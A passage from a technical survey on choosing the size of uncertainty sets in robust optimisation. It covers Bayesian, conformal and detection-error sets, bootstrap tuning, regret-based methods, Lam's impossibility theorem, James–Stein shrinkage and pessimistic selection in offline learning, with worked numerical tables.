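Gupta also shows that, for linear constraints, the smaller sets can keep their 95% guarantee over repeated samples as the sample grows, when the true problem has a unique best decision. This is because the chosen decision converges, so it behaves more and more like one fixed in advance. With worthless activities, the stakes shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but noise alone still determines their proportions, so the theorem gives little reassurance in that case.

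Gupta's portfolio test used monthly returns on 12 US industry portfolios from March 1998 to December 2014. Each month, the investor maximised expected return subject to a 6% cap on the average loss in the worst 10% of months. The unknown parameters were the probabilities attached to the latest 36 months of returns, and the guarantee level was 90%.

| Method | Average monthly return | Average loss in the worst 10% of months |
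|---|---|---|
| Plug-in rule | 0.52% | 8.72% |
| Equal split | 0.59% | 7.94% |
| Bayesian set, mean and covariance | 0.40% | 4.93% |
| Bayesian set, relative entropy | 0.41% | 5.95% |
| Confidence set, chi-square radius | −0.02% | 0.09% |

The confidence set often led to no investment. The Bayesian sets stayed under the cap but earned less than an equal split, which exceeded the cap. These results cover a single stretch of history. The method also assumes that months are independent draws, which is doubtful for returns, though that arguably makes this a harder test.

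In a simulation with 300 observations, Gupta also gave the method a deliberately bad prior. The portfolio kept to its risk limit in at least 90% of samples until the prior carried as much weight as about 174 observations. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2025) extends the approach. It builds sets of outcome distributions from the posterior and turns the worst-case problem into an ordinary one-stage optimisation.

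### Detection-error probabilities

One can also size the set by asking whether the worst-case parameter is believable, rather than how often a bound holds. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, argue that a decision-maker should worry about models that her data could not easily rule out. They use this idea to set the strength of the opponent in the multiplier model, and then to judge how much of the reward for bearing financial risk could come from investors' doubts about their models.

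The calculation is simple in the Gaussian case. Suppose the true parameter is either θ̂ or the worst-case θ*, with equal prior odds, and a statistician sees a new sample of the same size.

1. The best test picks whichever parameter makes the new estimate more likely.
2. Only the position of the new estimate along the line from θ̂ to θ* matters, and the test switches at the midpoint.
3. θ* lies on the edge of the ellipsoid, κ standard errors from θ̂. The test errs when noise carries the new estimate past the midpoint, κ/2 standard errors away, which has probability Φ(−κ/2) under either parameter.

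Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound on the error because the exact error is hard to compute in their continuous-time models. In the Gaussian case, the bound is ½exp(−κ²/8), which is fairly loose.

| Radius κ | Exact detection error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 44% |
| 1.645 | 21% | 36% |
| 2.45 | 11% | 24% |
| 4.28 | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| 11.15 | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 11 million |

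By this standard, the chi-square radius for 100 parameters is far too large, since it guards against a parameter that the test would almost always distinguish from the estimate. The table also helps interpret a penalty weight, since a weight of λ matches the radius κ = λs. In the running example, λ = 4.1 corresponds to an error of 31%. With 100 times the data and the same λ, the error rises to 44%, so the opponent can choose only models that the test can barely distinguish from the estimate.

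However, the test treats θ̂ as a model specified in advance. An estimate of 100 payoffs typically lies about ten standard errors from the truth, so a test on a fresh sample would almost never confuse the two. A decision-maker who considers only parameters that are hard to distinguish from θ̂ will therefore leave out the true one. The detection error is a good check on a single alternative, but it does not account for the search over decisions that Scheffé's argument covers. Anderson and colleagues describe their decision problem as too simple in some ways, since it compares only two models, gives them equal odds and treats both mistakes as equally serious.

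### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction avoids the Gaussian assumption. It requires only that past and future outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Johnstone and Cox used it to build ellipsoids for robust optimisation:

1. Split the past outcomes into two parts. Use one part to estimate the centre and the covariance matrix.
2. For each outcome in the other part, compute its distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations as in the ellipsoids above.
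3. With m such distances, take the one ranked 0.95(m + 1) from the smallest, rounding up, as the radius. If m is 99, this is the 95th.

The next outcome's distance is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 distances, so the ellipsoid contains that outcome at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size or distribution.

The guarantee covers the next outcome, not θ. Conformal prediction cannot cover θ in the same way, because nobody observes past values of θ from which to compute distances. A set for the next outcome can be much larger than one for θ. In the earlier illustration, where single outcomes of activity one have a standard deviation of 4, a 95% interval for the next one extends about 8 either side of the mean, however large the sample. Someone who applied the robust rule to that interval, with only activity one on offer, would never take it, even if she could run it thousands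 of times. The conformal set is a better fit when a single outcome matters, as when a capacity limit must hold tomorrow.

Covering the whole outcome vector is more than one decision needs. If ten outcomes are Gaussian and their mean and covariance are well known, the 95% ellipsoid has a radius near 4.28. The next outcome is independent of the decision, so the payoff falls below the worst case in the ellipsoid about once in 100,000 times. This may partly explain why Johnstone and Cox's sets came closer to the target coverage than normal-theory ellipsoids but did not lead to better decisions in simulations with Gaussian and heavier-tailed costs. In two of their three settings, ignoring uncertainty gave lower bad-case costs than any robust method. They caution that the comparison may be unfair, because the normal-theory sets missed their coverage target.

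Later work fits the set to the decision. Bao and colleagues (2025) select from a finite list of candidate conformal sets. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) learn the faces of a polyhedron by minimising the worst-case loss over the set. Learning the faces and setting the radius on the same data makes the set too small, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. Chen, Zhou and Zhu restore the guarantee by computing the final radius on fresh data.

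In the experiments with a 90% target, the recalibrated polyhedron had coverage close to 90%, and its worst-case cost was the lowest or close to the lowest among the methods that met the target. Some competing sets had a smaller volume but did not consistently give lower worst-case cost or regret. A set with a small volume can still extend far in the direction that is worst for the decision.

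## Tuning the amount of robustness on performance

An analyst who chooses an uncertainty set with 95% coverage fixes the amount of robustness before seeing how well the robust decision performs. Users of the lasso and ridge regression usually try several penalty weights instead and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. The amount of robustness can be tuned the same way, but the obvious score, the average payoff on new data, can be a poor guide.

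### Why a little robustness is cheap

*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) studies payoffs that are strictly concave in the decision and depend on a random outcome, such as next month's demand. The plug-in rule gives each of the n past outcomes a probability of 1/n and maximises the average payoff. In the robust version, the imagined opponent from the penalty rule may change these probabilities, with a penalty of 1/δ per unit of relative entropy. A δ of zero gives the plug-in rule, and a larger δ gives more robustness.

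For small δ, the opponent lowers the expected payoff by about δ/2 times the variance of the payoff. This is the quadratic penalty with the variance of a single outcome in place of the variance of the estimation error. If the payoff is linear in the outcomes and θ̂ is their average, the outcome variance is n times the error variance, so λ = nδ.

Robustness has very different effects on the mean and the variance of the payoff. The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data.

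1. The robust decision is x* + δπ, to a first approximation, where x* is the truly best decision and π is a fixed direction. Robustness moves the decision away from x* by a distance proportional to δ.
2. The mean payoff is at its peak at x*, so its slope there is zero. A small step costs an amount proportional to δ².
3. The variance is not at its minimum at x*, so its slope there is not zero. The same step cuts the variance by an amount proportional to δ.

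With relative entropy, mean payoff falls by (δ²/2)A and variance falls by 2δA, where A is a positive number that depends on the problem.

For one activity with the quadratic cost and an accurately known payoff, reducing the stake by a fraction s loses s² of the best mean payoff and removes 2s − s² of the variance. A 10% reduction therefore loses 1% of the mean and removes 19% of the variance. Halving the stake loses 25% of the mean and removes 75% of the variance, which is a much worse trade-off.

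With limited data, the mean payoff changes by a further δρ/(2n), where ρ can be positive or negative. Robustness changes how much the decision varies from sample to sample, and this variation lowers the mean of a concave payoff. If robustness makes the decision more stable, ρ tends to be positive, and a small δ can raise the mean payoff. The effect disappears as n grows.

The variance in this theory comes mostly from the next outcome, not from estimation error. Gotoh and colleagues argue that it still measures fragility, because small errors in the probabilities matter more when payoffs are widely spread. For linear payoffs this is right, since a 19% cut in the outcome variance also cuts the squared standard error of the estimated payoff by 19%. But only the standard error shrinks as data accumulate. A decision-maker with 50,000 observations would see nearly the same trade-off as one with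 500 and might choose the same δ, although her estimation error variance is a hundredth as large. She would then be giving up expected payoff mostly to avoid risky outcomes and hardly at all to avoid estimation error.

### Estimating the trade-off with the bootstrap

Computing the true trade-off requires knowing the distribution of outcomes. Gotoh and colleagues instead estimate the trade-off with the bootstrap, which treats the observed data as the whole population and draws new samples from them.

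1. Choose a list of values for δ, including zero.
2. Draw n outcomes at random from the n observed ones, with replacement. Some outcomes will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Solve the robust problem on this new sample for every δ on the list.
4. Compute the mean and variance of each decision's payoff over the original data, which stand in for the truth.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
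6. For each δ, average the means. For the variance, average the variances and add the variance of the means across the repetitions.
7. Plot the mean against the variance and choose a δ at which further cuts in variance start to cost a lot of mean payoff.

The sum in step 6 includes the randomness of the next outcome and the variation in the decision from sample to sample, which is usually much smaller. The procedure solves one robust problem for every δ in every repetition, which takes little computation for convex problems of moderate size.

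They tested the method on an inventory problem where the true demand distribution is known. A shop buys units at 2 and sells them at 30. Demand is exponential, with a mean of 10 with probability 0.7 and a mean of 100 with probability 0.3. They drew 10, 30 or 50 past demands, solved the robust problem, recorded the payoff on one new demand and repeated this many times. The gap between the actual trade-off and the one for unlimited data shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of past demands.

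After they rescaled both curves to run from 1 with no robustness to 0 at δ = 100, the bootstrap curve also came closer to the actual curve as n grew. They consider the shape sufficient, because doubling a curve in both directions doesn't change the choice. However, they rescaled the mean and the variance separately. If the bootstrap estimated only half the actual loss of mean payoff but got the variance right, the rescaled curves would still match, and the user would choose too much robustness.

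### What the tuned rules achieved

The first real example is a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, on a public breast cancer diagnosis data set of 569 cases. Gotoh and colleagues used ten measurements per case and 25 bootstrap samples. The payoff is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model's probabilities fit the outcomes. In the bootstrap estimates, the average payoff was highest at δ = 0.2, where it was 1.1% better than with the plug-in rule and the variance was 33% lower. At δ = 0.4, the estimated average was about the same as with the plug-in rule and the variance was almost 40% lower. In a separate check, they fitted a model with three measurements to 285 cases and tested it on the other 284, and the values of δ suggested by the bootstrap curve again did well.

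The second example is a portfolio of ten US industries, with only 50 months of returns, from April 1968 to June 1972. Holdings had to add up to one, with each between −1 and 1. The payoff was the utility −exp(−R), where R is the portfolio's monthly return. At δ = 3, the estimated variance was 42% lower than with the plug-in rule, and expected utility was 0.07% lower.

The 0.07% loss in utility is larger than it sounds. Monthly returns are a few per cent, so the utility is close to −1 + R, and the loss is equivalent to giving up about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 points a year. Many investors would accept this for a 24% cut in the standard deviation.

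Gotoh and colleagues judged a δ between 2 and 5 to be reasonable, because the variance falls more slowly and the cost rises beyond 5. They then worked out which δ gives the same decision as a set that contains the true distribution with a given confidence:

| Confidence level | Equivalent δ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 55 |
| 95% | 58 |
| 99% | 63 |

All three are more than ten times the reasonable range, and moving from 90% to 99% barely matters. The sets are this large because they cover the whole distribution of returns, which has 49 free probabilities when 50 months are observed. The chi-square calculation therefore gives a radius of roughly eight standard errors. At 90%, covering the ten mean returns would take 4.0 standard errors, and covering the mean of one fixed portfolio would take 1.28. By contrast, δ = 3 corresponds to a κ of about 0.85 if a portfolio's monthly standard deviation is about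 4%.

They tested all of these portfolios on three later 50-month periods, the last ending in March 1985. In every period, more robustness lowered both the mean utility and its variance. The high-confidence portfolios had low variance but substantially lower expected utility.

### Why the average alone can choose no robustness

In the portfolio example, the estimated average utility was highest at δ = 0. A user who tuned on the average would have picked the plug-in rule, despite having only 50 months of data for ten assets.

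By the formulas above, a small δ changes the average payoff by δρ/(2n) − (δ²/2)A. If ρ is zero or negative, any positive δ lowers the average. If ρ is positive, the best δ is ρ/(2nA), and the gain is ρ²/(8n²A). The best δ shrinks like 1/n and the gain like 1/n², which fits Henry Lam's theorem, covered in the next section, on how little can be gained over the plug-in rule. Since λ = nδ, tuning δ for the best average payoff gives a roughly constant λ, whose effect fades as data accumulate.

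When ρ is negative, the formula gives a negative best δ, which means planning for outcomes slightly better than the data suggest. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that a user who considers optimistic as well as pessimistic decisions can always beat the plug-in rule on average cost. However, optimism makes the expected cost more sensitive to model errors, while the original purpose was to make it less sensitive.

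Average payoff is therefore a sound score for someone who cares only about the average. Someone who also wants protection has to specify how much they value it, because the average payoff does not include that value.

### Trade-offs between the mean and sensitivity

The 2026 paper generalises the variance to worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case expected cost rises as the uncertainty set starts to grow from a single point. For a set based on relative entropy, this sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. For a set that limits the total change in probabilities, it is half the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost.

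For the ellipsoid around θ̂, the worst payoff falls by √(x'Vx) for each unit of κ, so the sensitivity is the standard error of the estimated payoff. Increasing κ then traces a curve of estimated payoff against standard error. In the running example:

| κ | Estimated payoff | Standard error | Payoff given up | Standard error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.81 | – | – |
| 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1% | 13% |
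| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 11% | 38% |
| 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 39% | 70% |
| 2.00 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 74% | 91% |

The first small step is nearly free, as the theory predicts. (The payoffs in the table assume that the estimates are right, so an analyst who wants out-of-sample figures still needs the bootstrap or fresh data.)

The trade-off from robustness is not always so favourable. Gotoh and colleagues simulated 100 demands for a shop that pays 2 per unit, sells at 10 and loses 4 for each unit of unmet demand. Demand is usually small but occasionally very large. The plug-in rule orders 24 units and has an expected profit of 13.2. One robust order lowers the expected profit by 22%, to 10.3, and the sensitivity by 10%, from 211 to 190. (The paper prints 7.7% for the reduction in sensitivity, which does not match its own numbers.) The percentages make the trade-off look worse than it is, because the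 expected profit is small compared with its standard deviation of about 150. In absolute terms, the shop gives up 2.9 of expected profit to reduce the standard deviation by about 15.

The type of set mattered more than its size in this example. A set with a smooth measure of distance, similar to relative entropy, raised the order from 24 to 44 units, which protects against large unmet demand. A set that only caps how far the probability of any outcome may rise lowered the order to 18. Its sensitivity measure depends on the gap between the average cost and the lowest cost, so it shortened the low-cost tail and lengthened the high-cost one. Checking the distribution of costs under the plug-in decision first would have shown that the high-cost tail was the problem.

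When the trade-off is poor, changing the problem may help more than changing κ. In the same example, the shop could pay a fair price for the right to return unsold units for a refund of 0.75 each. With an order of 44 units, this lowered the sensitivity from 186 to 178 without changing the expected profit.

### Starting from a target payoff

Some decision-makers find it easier to name an acceptable payoff than a radius or an exchange rate between mean and variance. Brown and Sim (2009) and Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) developed methods for finding the most robust decision that meets a given target T. The two versions both have a simple form in the Gaussian problem.

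One version picks the largest κ for which some decision still has a worst-case payoff of at least a target T. A decision with estimated payoff m and standard error s meets the target in the worst case for every κ up to (m − T)/s, so the method maximises this ratio. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that a decision earns at least T is Φ((m − T)/s), so the method also maximises this probability. For T = 0.17 in the running example, it gives κ = 1 and the decision (0.275, 0.515), which has an 84% probability of reaching the target.

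In the other version, which Kurtz and van Parys (2026) describe in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, the decision must earn at least T if the estimate is exactly right. If the estimate is wrong, the payoff may fall short of T by at most α times the distance between θ and θ̂, and the method makes α as small as possible. When distance is measured in standard errors, the smallest α for a given decision is the standard error of its estimated payoff. The method therefore minimises this standard error among decisions with an estimated payoff of at least T. With a target of 0.41, it chooses the same decision as before and guarantees a payoff of at least 0.41 − 0.24k if θ is k standard errors from θ̂. Unlike the guarantee of a robust rule, this one holds however far θ is from θ̂.

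Kurtz and van Parys prove that, for convex problems, at least one solution of the second version is also an ordinary robust solution for some radius. Setting a target is therefore another way to choose κ, and often a more natural one for a manager with a budget to meet.

Setting the target as a percentage of the plug-in decision's apparent payoff is risky because the optimizer's curse inflates that payoff. In the running example, 90% of the apparent payoff is 0.61, which corresponds to a κ of just under 0.5. But the bias-corrected value of the plug-in decision was zero, so 0.61 may be more than any decision can achieve.

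### Reporting regret and miscoverage for each size

Analysts can also use conformal methods to estimate how much performance they lose at each set size. In *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, Zhou and Zhu (2026) take a family of sets of increasing size and use past outcomes to compute the miscoverage and regret for each size. Miscoverage is how often the outcome falls outside the set. Regret is how much worse the robust decision performs than the best decision in hindsight for that outcome.

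A plain average over n past outcomes could understate the true figure, so they add one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss B:

(n × average loss + B)/(n + 1).

If 5 of 49 outcomes fall outside the set, the reported miscoverage is (5 + 1)/50 = 12%, compared with a raw figure of 10.2%. If past and future outcomes are exchangeable, the reported figure is, on average, at least the true expected loss. This is because its average is n/(n + 1) times the true expected loss plus B/(n + 1), where n is the number of past outcomes and B is the largest possible loss (1 for miscoverage).

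The guarantee holds for a size fixed in advance. A user who picks the most attractive size from the whole list will tend to pick one whose figures for regret and miscoverage are too low, which is the optimizer's curse again. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the data in half. The user chooses a size from the first half and reads its final figures from the second.

They tested the method on four simulated problems: a linear programme, inventory, a portfolio and a shortest path. With up to 50 past outcomes, their estimates were upper bounds far more often than plain averages were. Three common rules that aim for 5% miscoverage had high regret. The new method found sizes close to the best compromise for a stated preference between regret and miscoverage.

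The method needs a bound B on the loss, which is often unknown for regret. Replacing it with the largest loss in the sample, as they did in some tests, loses the formal guarantee. It is also doubtful that miscoverage is the right quantity to trade against regret, because an outcome outside the set does harm only if it lowers the payoff of the chosen decision. A user who cares about bad payoffs could apply the same formula to the size of the shortfall instead.

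### Doing well at every radius

Kurtz and van Parys avoid choosing a single radius. For each κ in a range, they compare the worst-case payoff of a decision with the best worst-case payoff that any decision could achieve at that κ. They call the difference adversarial regret, and they choose the decision whose largest adversarial regret over the range is smallest. (They also allow the permitted regret to grow with the radius.)

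In the Gaussian problem, the worst-case payoff of a fixed decision falls in a straight line as κ rises, while the best achievable worst case is a convex function of κ. The difference is therefore convex and largest at one end of the range, so it is enough to check the two ends. For κ between 0 and 2 in the running example, the results are:

| Decision | Adversarial regret at κ = 0 | Adversarial regret at κ = 2 |
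|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (1.0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Robust rule, κ = 1 (0.275, 0.515) | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Robust rule, κ = 2 (0.051, 0.278) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Smallest maximum (0.376, 0.544) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For every radius in the range, the worst case of the last decision is at most 0.20 below the best possible. This is also the ordinary robust decision for κ = 0.83, so here the method amounts to a rule for choosing κ. The user still has to choose the range, but that choice matters less. Extending the range to 3.25, where the robust rule does nothing, only raises the equivalent κ to 1.09. In other problems the method can produce a new decision, as in Kurtz and van Parys's example of locating a service hub, where their solution differs from the robust solution for every radius.

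Their experiments also show that a set's coverage can tell us little about its performance. The task was to meet a minimum total weight at the lowest cost by choosing from 50 goods with random costs. They used 4,000 observations to build ellipsoids around the average costs and 1,000 to test the decisions. The best compromises between average and bad-case costs came from very small ellipsoids, which contained no training or test observations. Larger sets made both the average and the bad cases worse.

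The dimension explains most of this, as it does for the chi-square radius. With 50 Gaussian costs, a typical observation lies about 7 standard deviations from the mean. The largest of the well-performing empty sets had a radius of about 3, which is ample for a single decision.

These ellipsoids also describe the spread of single observations rather than the error of the average. With 4,000 observations, a radius of 3 standard deviations is about 190 standard errors. The experiment therefore tests protection against unlucky outcomes, and its results don't show which κ works best against estimation error.

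On Gaussian data, the new method balanced average and bad-case costs better than the alternatives in most of its settings. The target-based method came close, but its results depended heavily on the chosen target.

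## When robust rules earn more than the plug-in rule

When Gotoh and colleagues tuned robustness on ten industry portfolios, the best average payoff came with no robustness. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that if the payoff is smooth and the number of parameters is fixed, no penalty or uncertainty set that vanishes as data accumulate can improve on the plug-in rule's distribution of regret to first order in large samples. Robust rules earn more in some problems that break these conditions, such as decisions with many noisy components and the choice of one option from a list.

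### What a small shift does to regret

Suppose robustness moves the decision by hK, where K is a fixed direction and h sets the size of the shift. (Lam writes λ for h, but here λ is the penalty weight.) Near the truly best decision b, a smooth payoff is roughly quadratic, so the regret of a decision x is about ½(x − b)'H(x − b), where the matrix H describes how sharply the payoff curves.

1. The plug-in decision misses b by a random error e, which is roughly Gaussian with mean zero and shrinks like 1/√n. Its regret, ½e'He, shrinks like 1/n.
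2. The robust decision misses b by e + hK, so its regret is ½e'He + ½h²K'HK + hK'He.
3. The middle term is a fixed loss proportional to h².
4. The last term is noise with mean zero. Its mean is zero even among samples with the same plug-in regret, because e and −e are equally likely and give the same ½e'He.

The robust rule's regret is therefore the plug-in rule's regret plus a fixed loss and extra noise. For any non-decreasing convex function f, the average of f(regret) is no higher under the plug-in rule, so a particularly strong aversion to large regrets is no reason to switch to the robust rule.

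If h shrinks faster than 1/√n, the extra terms become negligible and the two rules perform alike. If h shrinks more slowly, the fixed loss dominates the other terms. If h is proportional to 1/√n, all three terms have the same order and the robust rule is measurably worse.

An ellipsoid with a fixed κ falls into this middle case, since it moves the decision by about κ standard errors. With the quadratic cost and one activity whose true payoff is many standard errors above zero, the set rule chooses θ̂ − κs. Its average regret is ½s²(1 + κ²), compared with ½s² for the plug-in rule. So κ = 1 doubles the average regret and κ = 1.645 multiplies it by 3.7, however large the sample. A fixed penalty weight avoids this increase because its shift λVx shrinks like 1/n.

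Lam extends the result to fitted parametric models, to Bayesian decisions, and to constrained problems in which the same constraints bind for the data-driven decision as for the best one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) shows that the plug-in rule can also be first-order optimal for worst-case regret. In that paper's setting, this holds over a small set of distributions when the plug-in decision is unique.

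The theorem ranks rules by the payoff they actually earn. Someone who must also promise a minimum payoff needs a bound on the loss, which the worst-case rule provides and the plug-in rule doesn't. *Certified Decisions* (2025) considers rules that pair each decision with a bound on its loss that holds with a stated confidence. For any such rule, there is a confidence set over which minimising the worst loss does essentially as well or better.

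### Ridge regression and the limits of the theorem

Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proved in 1970 that some positive ridge penalty always gives a lower mean squared error than ordinary least squares, even in large samples. With uncorrelated features of equal scale, the squared error of the coefficients equals the regret, so their result looks like a counterexample.

Lam argues that the gain is too small to show up in the theorem. With a ridge weight proportional to 1/n, average regret falls by an amount of order 1/n². The regret itself is of order 1/n, so the relative improvement shrinks to zero as n grows. He adds that the noise term, of order 1/n^1.5, is larger than the gain and "washes away" the benefit. That argument is less convincing, because the noise averages to zero, so someone who faces many such regressions would keep the gain. Either way, the gain is tiny when n is large and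 there are few coefficients.

The theorem does not cover small samples, models with many parameters relative to the sample size, payoffs with kinks or ties, or many related problems that can share data. It also requires the adjustment to vanish as n grows. Lam and Wang (2026) show in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* that this restriction matters, because a first-order gain requires both correct side information and an adjustment that does not vanish.

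Suppose an analyst estimates the payoff of an outdoor market from past days and also knows the exact long-run average temperature. If the sampled days were unusually warm, the estimated payoff is probably too high, and she can lower it. When the errors in the two averages have a correlation of 0.6, the best correction removes 36% of the variance of the estimate, and average regret falls by the same share at every sample size. She must keep applying the correction at full strength as data accumulate. If the correlation is zero, knowing the average temperature does not help. Lam and Wang point out that this correction is the control-variate method from simulation.

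Robust rules sometimes exploit side information without anyone intending them to. In one of Lam and Wang's examples, an uncertainty set of distributions substantially improves least-squares regression when the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, but not when they are normal. For regression that minimises absolute errors, the reverse holds. Their own method cut costs in eight of nine tests on inventory problems built from real data.

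Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, study linear payoffs over a bounded convex set of decisions with Gaussian data. The plug-in rule's regret shrinks like 1/n where the best decision changes smoothly with θ, but only like 1/√n where two very different decisions tie. No other rule achieves a faster rate in either case. Their bounds imply that, at any sample size, the plug-in rule's worst-case regret over all θ is at most about seven times the lowest any rule can achieve, which still leaves room for useful improvements.

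### Scaling down many noisy stakes

Suppose the payoff is θ'x − ½|x|² and the d estimates are independent, each with error variance v, so V = vI. The rule x = cθ̂ multiplies every plug-in stake by the same number c.

1. The estimate is unbiased, so θ'x averages c|θ|².
2. Noise adds v to the average square of each estimate, so |θ̂|² averages |θ|² + dv.
3. The expected payoff is therefore c|θ|² − (c²/2)(|θ|² + dv).
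4. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best scale, c = |θ|²/(|θ|² + dv).

The best scale is always below one. The plug-in rule earns ½(|θ|² − dv) on average, which is negative once the total noise dv exceeds |θ|². The table shows average payoffs as a share of ½|θ|², the payoff with perfect knowledge.

| Noise ratio dv/\|θ\|² | Best scale | Plug-in payoff | Payoff at the best scale |
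|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 90% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 75% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.33 | −100% | 33% |

Scaling hardly matters when the ratio is below 0.1, which means that a typical true payoff is more than three standard errors from zero. When a typical payoff is one standard error from zero, the ratio is 1 and scaling recovers half of the attainable payoff. An analyst can estimate the ratio from the average of θ̂ᵢ²/v over the activities, which is about 11 when the ratio is 0.1 and about 2 when it is 1.

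The gain over the plug-in rule is (dv)²/(2(|θ|² + dv)). If d is fixed and v shrinks like 1/n, the gain shrinks like 1/n², just as in ridge regression. If the number of activities grows along with the data, so that dv does not shrink, the gain can persist indefinitely. (The portfolio example uses the same calculation with the covariance of returns.)

The best scale depends on |θ|², which nobody knows. But it equals 1 − dv/(|θ|² + dv), and |θ̂|² is an unbiased estimate of the denominator. The James–Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, uses nearly this formula:

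c = 1 − (d − 2)v/|θ̂|².

When θ has three or more components, it has a lower mean squared error than θ̂ for every θ. Regret with the quadratic cost is ½|x − θ|², so the corresponding decision also earns more on average than the plug-in rule for every θ.

1. Write x = θ̂ − g, where g = (d − 2)vθ̂/|θ̂|². The average of |x − θ|² is dv − 2E[(θ̂ − θ)'g] + E|g|².
2. For Gaussian errors, integration by parts shows that E[(θ̂ − θ)'g] is v times the average of the sum of the derivatives ∂gᵢ/∂θ̂ᵢ. That sum is (d − 2)²v/|θ̂|².
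3. |g|² is (d − 2)²v²/|θ̂|², so the whole expression equals dv − (d − 2)²v²E[1/|θ̂|²], which is below dv.

The number of activities matters because the right scale must be estimated from the data. With a noise ratio of 1, the plug-in rule earns nothing on average and the ideal scale earns 50% of the attainable payoff. By the formula above, the James–Stein rule earns 14% with three activities, 38% with ten and 49% with a hundred. The two-activity example has too few activities for any guarantee, and its unequal standard errors make a single scale a poor choice anyway.

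Both robust rules also scale down the plug-in decision when V = vI. The penalty multiplies it by 1/(1 + λv), which is the best scale when λ = d/|θ|², the reciprocal of the average squared true payoff. This λ does not depend on the amount of data. The ellipsoid multiplies the plug-in decision by 1 − κ√v/|θ̂|, which matches James–Stein when κ = (d − 2)√v/|θ̂|. With ten activities and a noise ratio of 1, that κ is typically about 1.8. The chi-square radius of 4.28 would shrink the decision to about 4% of its plug-in size and lose most of the gain. As data accumulate, the matching κ falls like 1/√n, so a fixed κ eventually does harm.

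Shrinkage has improved estimates from real experiments. Mudd and colleagues compared 167 online experiments with replications. Pulling every estimate towards a common value by the same rule reduced the mean absolute error by 12%, and letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments reduced it by 21%. But better estimates need not change decisions. A company that launches every product change with a positive estimate will launch the same ones after shrinking the estimates towards zero. If all standard errors are equal, scaling the estimates also leaves their ranking unchanged.

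### Picking one option from fixed data

The ranking can change when standard errors differ. Suppose the decision-maker in the running example must take one unit of exactly one activity, at equal cost, and cannot collect more data. The plug-in rule picks activity one. A lower bound with κ = 1 picks activity two, because its lower bound is 0.4 and activity one's is 0.2.

A Bayesian whose prior for each payoff has mean zero and variance τ² expects a payoff of 1.0 × τ²/(τ² + 0.64) from activity one and 0.6 × τ²/(τ² + 0.04) from activity two. She picks activity two when τ² is below about 0.86, which means she thinks true payoffs are usually within about 0.9 of zero.

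Machine-learning researchers study this choice as offline or batch learning, and call the lower-bound rule pessimistic. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why the plug-in rule can fail. Let p be the option it picks and b the best one. Then

θ_b − θ_p = (θ_b − θ̂_b) + (θ̂_b − θ̂_p) + (θ̂_p − θ_p).

The error in the estimate for b averages zero, and the difference between the two estimates is never positive. The remaining term is the overestimate of the chosen option, known as the optimizer's curse. It can be large if even one option has very few observations.

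The lower-bound rule chooses the option with the highest θ̂ᵢ − Γᵢ. Suppose each true value θᵢ lies within Γᵢ of its estimate θ̂ᵢ, and let b be the best option. The chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of b, which is at least θ_b − 2Γ_b. Regret is therefore at most 2Γ_b, a limit that depends only on how well the data measure the best option, even though nobody knows which one that is. The same reasoning limits the plug-in rule's regret to Γ_b + Γ_p, where p is the option it picks, and this limit is large if p is badly measured.

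Jin and colleagues prove this for whole sequences of actions. They also show that, up to constants and factors that depend on the size of the problem, no method can guarantee less regret relative to the uncertainty about the best option. The guarantee needs a κ large enough to cover the whole list, such as 3.28 for a hundred independent options. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) shows that the guarantee still holds when the analyst picks κ after seeing the data, provided κ is at least that large and not many times larger. With a smaller κ, the limit on regret again depends on the worst-measured option.

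A guarantee that depends on the best option is useful only if the data measure that option well. The table gives the chance of picking the best of a hundred options when one is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the errors are independent and Gaussian. The optimistic rule in the last column picks the option with the highest upper bound, θ̂ᵢ + κsᵢ. The lower and upper bounds both use κ = 3.28.

| Standard errors | Plug-in | Lower bound | Upper bound |
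|---|---|---|---|
| Best option 0.1, all others 1 | almost 0% | 99.6% | almost 0% |
| Best option 1, all others 0.1 | 77% | 1.4% | almost 100% |

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved this pattern formally in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They study rules that pick the option with the highest sample mean plus α/√nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of observations of option i. A negative α gives a lower bound, a positive α gives an upper bound, and zero gives the plug-in rule. The worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for every α in a wide range around zero. In the worst case, the least-observed option matters and no adjustment can make up for the missing data.

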